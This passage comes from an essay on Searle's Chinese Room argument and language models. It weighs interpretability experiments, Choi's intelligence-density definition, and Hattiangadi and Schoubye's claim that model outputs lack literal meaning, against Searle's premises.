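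SelfAwarePatterns also points out that philosophers who said the room understands were somewhat more likely to think that future AI systems could be conscious and that a person could survive mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. These correlations were weak. We would expect them if people's theories of the mind influenced their verdict on the room, but also if the verdict influenced their theories.

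Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree have some reliable way of judging the question. If 67% of doctors diagnose the same illness, their agreement counts because they have learned from earlier cases in which someone later found out what was wrong. Philosophers have no such record for systems like the Chinese Room. Most of them also learned of the case from the same few pages of Searle, or from a summary, so their verdicts aren't independent. Even universal agreement can be mistaken. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, almost everyone sees one of two equal lines as longer because of the arrowheads at the ends. Measuring the lines shows that they are equal, but there is no comparable way to measure understanding.

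The survey is better evidence about the word "understand". If most competent speakers won't apply it to the room, we learn something about the ordinary concept, the one Searle said he was using. Ned Block would reply that we sometimes have good reason to revise a concept.

A single fixed question also can't show which part of the story produces the verdict. An experiment could, by giving different groups different versions, such as a man with a ledger, a staff of thousands in a library, a fluent Chinese speaker who sticks to the rule book, or a machine with nobody inside. If far fewer people denied understanding in the library version than in the ledger version, that would support Hofstadter and Dennett's suspicion that the phrase "bits of paper" was responsible for much of the verdict. If the verdict changed when the man was removed, that would suggest people had been answering a question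 about him.

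## Language models and the premises, since 2022

In 2001 Robert Damper complained that Searle's story was science fiction because no program could converse freely. Such programs are now common. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, as the first language model that could hold a natural conversation. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that the debate is now "less hypothetical" because current models can pass the Turing test.

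None of this refutes Searle, who gave the room perfect answers from the start. A chatbot's mistakes don't support him either, because his claim also covers programs that never make them. Van Duijn and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The gap suggests that GPT-4 hadn't grasped the code as a person would. Newer models do much better, though likely answers still help them.

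People no longer have to imagine the program. Damper raised the puzzle of how it would remember the question before last. Language models do this simply by keeping the earlier conversation in their input. It is much harder to say how they store their knowledge, but researchers can examine the inside of a working model.

### The room with a language model in it

Suppose the man in the room runs a language model by hand. When somebody passes him a question in Chinese, he looks up the characters in an index, by shape alone, and replaces them with numbers. In Keller and Eisenmann's English example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with 359, 71 and 66291.

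The rule book pairs each of these numbers with a long list of further numbers, called a *vector*. The man multiplies the vectors by tables of stored numbers, the model's *weights*, and adds up the results. In a step called attention, he mixes some of the contents of the text's other vectors into each token's vector. He repeats these steps through dozens of stages, or *layers*, and ends up with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. He rolls dice to choose a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. Each token would take him centuries, as the earlier hand calculation showed, but Searle can allow him as long as he needs.

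This version strengthens Searle's claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Larry Hauser suspected that the original man would eventually pick up some Chinese, since he spent his days looking at it. The man in this version sees Chinese characters only when he uses the index, and otherwise sees decimals. He knows that he is multiplying 0.31 by −2.7, but he can't tell from the arithmetic that somebody has asked about a hamburger.

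Language models also give some support to the generality premise, the step from this man to other computers. Sprevak doubted that a man who does simultaneous jobs one at a time is still running the same program. But engineers say that the same language model runs on a laptop and in a data centre, even though the two machines divide up and order the multiplications differently. If those count as the same program, it's hard to see why the man's version shouldn't. A functionalist could answer that the engineers' idea of sameness isn't the one that matters for minds, but would then have to say which idea does.

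The new room adds no support for the part-whole premise, because the man's ignorance of Chinese is no better evidence than before of whether anything else in the room understands it.

### Do weights shuffle symbols?

Searle described the Chinese subsystem as knowing only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That was a fairly good description of Schank's SAM, whose programmers wrote a label for eating and a rule about where eating came in a restaurant visit. It fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote the model's rules. Its weights came from training it to predict the next token in a large amount of text.

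Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, stresses that these models represent tokens as vectors rather than as symbols, and that a word's vector depends on its context. A model represents "play" in "the children play" differently from "play" in "theatrical play". The model is therefore not a list of which word follows which, since a rule for what comes after "play" would have to include everything that came before it and how much each part mattered.

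Searle's description still fits in another way, because the man can carry out every step by recognising the numerals and following instructions, without asking what any vector is for. Searle made this point against the Churchlands in 1990, when they hoped that neural networks would escape his argument. Language models are neural networks, so his answer applies to them too.

But it does mean that "syntax" has to cover any calculation, including calculations on numbers that don't stand for words. With the term this broad, Searle's third premise is less like the logician's truism that a formula has no meaning until somebody gives it one. It becomes the claim that no calculation, whatever its structure, is enough for meaning.

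Learned weights also make it harder to say where a program's meaning comes from. Searle thought that programmers and users supply it. In SAM, for example, a programmer chose the label INGEST with eating in mind. But no programmer had a meaning in mind when training set a particular weight to 0.0137. If part of the model has come to track restaurants, people have to discover that after training.

This isn't enough to make its meaning intrinsic. People also discovered that the width of a tree's rings tracks rainfall, but trees don't think about rain. So we need to know how a model uses the information in its vectors, as well as what people can read from them.

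### What researchers find on the scratch paper

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that corresponded to single concepts and traced how these patterns affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a pattern for Texas, which then led to the answer, Austin. The method works only for some prompts, because researchers can't make sense of many of the patterns.

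In July 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues tried to find out what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says it. They calculated how a small change to the vectors in each layer would affect the words the model produced, immediately or later on. They averaged these effects over a thousand passages of text, because a vector might make the model say "French" in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. This gave them, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token. Their method, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, turns a vector into a ranked list of words.

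The researchers were looking only for what the model could report, but found that it also used these representations for reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the study, and their colleagues describe the main experiments in a commentary that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7, though neither number appeared in the sentence.

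In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers then replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". It gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and "Franc" as the currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest of these representations similarly left most basic abilities intact but damaged flexible reasoning.

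In the rebuilt room, an experimenter could do the same by secretly altering some numbers on the man's scratch paper. The man would go on multiplying without noticing, but the people outside would get a different answer about Spain's old currency.

This counts against Searle's description of the subsystem. If the numbers recorded only which words tend to follow which, you would expect the swap to spoil the Spanish. But the Spanish stayed intact, and several different answers about the language changed in a consistent way. So something in the model, unlike a tree ring in a tree, plays at least part of the role that the belief "this is Spanish" plays in a person.

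Searle could accept all of this and still deny that the model understands Spanish. The lens labels a vector with the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and he would say that those words are just more symbols and that only the researchers know what "French" means. He never denied that programs have complicated internal causes and effects, only that these are enough for meaning. Experiments on causes and effects can't settle that question for someone who thinks meaning requires something more.

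Functionalists don't have to treat the experiments as decisive either, because they disagree about how much of human mental organisation a machine needs. Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something is the same as having it in a global workspace, a store of information that the rest of the system can use. But they urge caution because the model lacks a body, a lasting memory of events, and most of the self-sustaining activity found in brains. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and say that their lens captures its workspace only approximately.

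The evidence is also thin. The company that makes the model ran the study, and outsiders can't inspect the model's weights, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about a model's abilities: how it behaves, what information it contains, and whether it uses that information. They rate evidence of the third kind as sparse for language understanding.

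### A rule book that can do any sum

A different argument starts from what the rule book would have to contain. In Chinese, as in English, you can ask what four times thirty-seven is, or put the same question about any other pair of numbers. A competent speaker could work out the answer. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, infers that the book can't be a list of questions and answers:

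1. If the room can pass for a Chinese speaker, it can answer sums about arbitrary numbers.
2. There are infinitely many such sums.
3. A finite book can't list infinitely many answers.
4. So the book contains a general method for doing sums.

An obvious objection is that no real conversation lasts for ever, and no real speaker can multiply numbers with a million digits. A big enough list might therefore do. Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981, with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Choi calculates how big the list would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

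10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰,

while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but Choi is clearly right that no book could work this way.

He builds a definition on this. A system's *intelligence density* is

log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of its description in bits,

where outputs are independent if you can't predict one from another. He puts a table of all products up to 100 × 100 at about 70,000 bits. It has 10,000 entries, so its density is 13.3 ÷ 70,000, or about 0.0002. The method children learn at school needs only the small multiplication table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all. For numbers with 1,000 digits, its density is roughly 6,600 ÷ 800, or about 8, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *memorizes* if its description has to grow along with its outputs, and *knows* if a fixed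 description produces ever more of them.

This distinction corrects a common picture of the room, in which the man looks up each question and copies out the answer next to it. Such a book would be impossible. But Searle never said that the book was a list, and even SAM used one restaurant script for many different stories. So Searle could always have granted the conclusion in step 4.

Choi then proposes that meaning in a given area *is* choosing and ordering operations so that they produce correct outputs. He says this refutes Searle's third premise wherever somebody can specify what counts as correct. If he is right about meaning, the premise is false for arithmetic. But he also requires that correctness not depend on anything beyond the operations, such as experience. Searle thinks meaning does depend on something beyond the operations, so he has no reason to accept the definition.

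Choi's definition of knowing addition leaves out a lot. Some participants in Kaernbach's experiment weren't told that their letters stood for numbers. If they also had rules for carrying, so that they could handle sums of any length, they would meet Choi's definition and still have no idea that they were adding.

Choi can fairly answer that he was talking about the rule book, since he says the *book* must know. But this leads back to the question of whether something other than the man can understand, and the infinity of sums doesn't help answer that. Choi concedes most of this near the end of his paper, where he calls his account of intentionality a competing frame rather than a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms, and leaves understanding, as opposed to knowing, to later work.

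### Meaningless outputs, without a room

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion close to Searle's from two premises that they state at the outset:

1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

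For the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Most people would probably still say that what she said was false. If so, the meaning of her sentence depends on what she intended, even though another meaning would have suited the situation better.

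They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. A word is a sound or a mark that people could have used for anything, so somebody who uses it has to follow one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. The speaker doesn't need to think about these conventions. In their account, it's enough that she has a concept corresponding to the word and that a thought containing that concept explains why she says what she does.

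Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, for several reasons, that language models don't meet even this modest standard. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. The model starts from the same code for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the club. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or proteins, and they say that nothing in its vectors identifies what it is processing as language.

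Finally, they imagine a language called English\*, which has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. If people had written the same training texts in English\*, the model would presumably have the same weights. So the weights can't determine which language the model is using.

On this view, a chatbot's answer is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they often learn something true by doing so. This resembles Searle's derived intentionality but attributes less meaning to the answer. The two philosophers say that a photocopy of a book has meaning because it preserves what the author meant, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't preserve anybody's intentions in that way.

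Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument assumes much less than Searle's. It doesn't depend on what a man would notice, or on whether his ignorance extends to the system around him. It is about language models as they are now built and trained, not every possible program, so it doesn't need the generality premise either. And because Hattiangadi and Schoubye say what an intention would consist in, other people can look for one. But their conclusion is narrower than Searle's. It concerns the meaning of what a model writes, and leaves open whether some other program could mean what it says.

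In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) comes to a related view. He holds that a model's outputs count as correct or justified only because people assess them and answer for the results, however capable the model is. No discovery about how models work could refute this view, but one could refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, which relies on claims about how models work.

### Bats, Peano and the aardvark

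Some of the best evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise comes from Keller and Eisenmann, who weren't replying to them but also use "bat" as an example. They say the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both animals and sports equipment, but attention may remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model starts with a single code for both kinds of bat, but it ends up using a different one.

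Keller and Eisenmann also argue that a simple training goal does not imply simple processing. They point out that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

The Spanish experiment gives further reason to doubt the premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye want an internal representation that explains what the speaker says, and the representation that the researchers swapped does explain why the model says "Peseta" or "Franc". They can still ask what makes it a representation of Spanish, and their best argument on that point is the one about English\*.

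It is less damaging than it looks, though. If "bat" meant teapot, people wouldn't write that bats hang upside down in caves. For the texts to stay the same, speakers of English\* would need a world that matched ours sentence by sentence once you translated the words. A model trained on those texts would have captured the structure the two worlds share, and would fail only to settle which world it was about. There is some evidence that text carries this sort of structure. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models trained only on text arranged colour words much as human perception arranges colours.

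Something else would then have to connect the model to our world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2024 that the history of the model's words does this, since the model got them from us. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is now false, because Gödel proved it. But when she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him.

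Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor, although you learned the name from people who were. To borrow a name, you have to intend to use it as the people you got it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight. They admit that they have no clear argument that a model can have one, though they see none that it can't.

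Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Searle's narrow claim survives. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so referring to something takes much less than understanding it. A word's history also isn't part of the program. If somebody typed in random numbers and happened to produce exactly the same weights, that model would run the same program without having learned its words from anyone. As with the Robot Reply, whatever connected the symbols to the world would be something added to the program.
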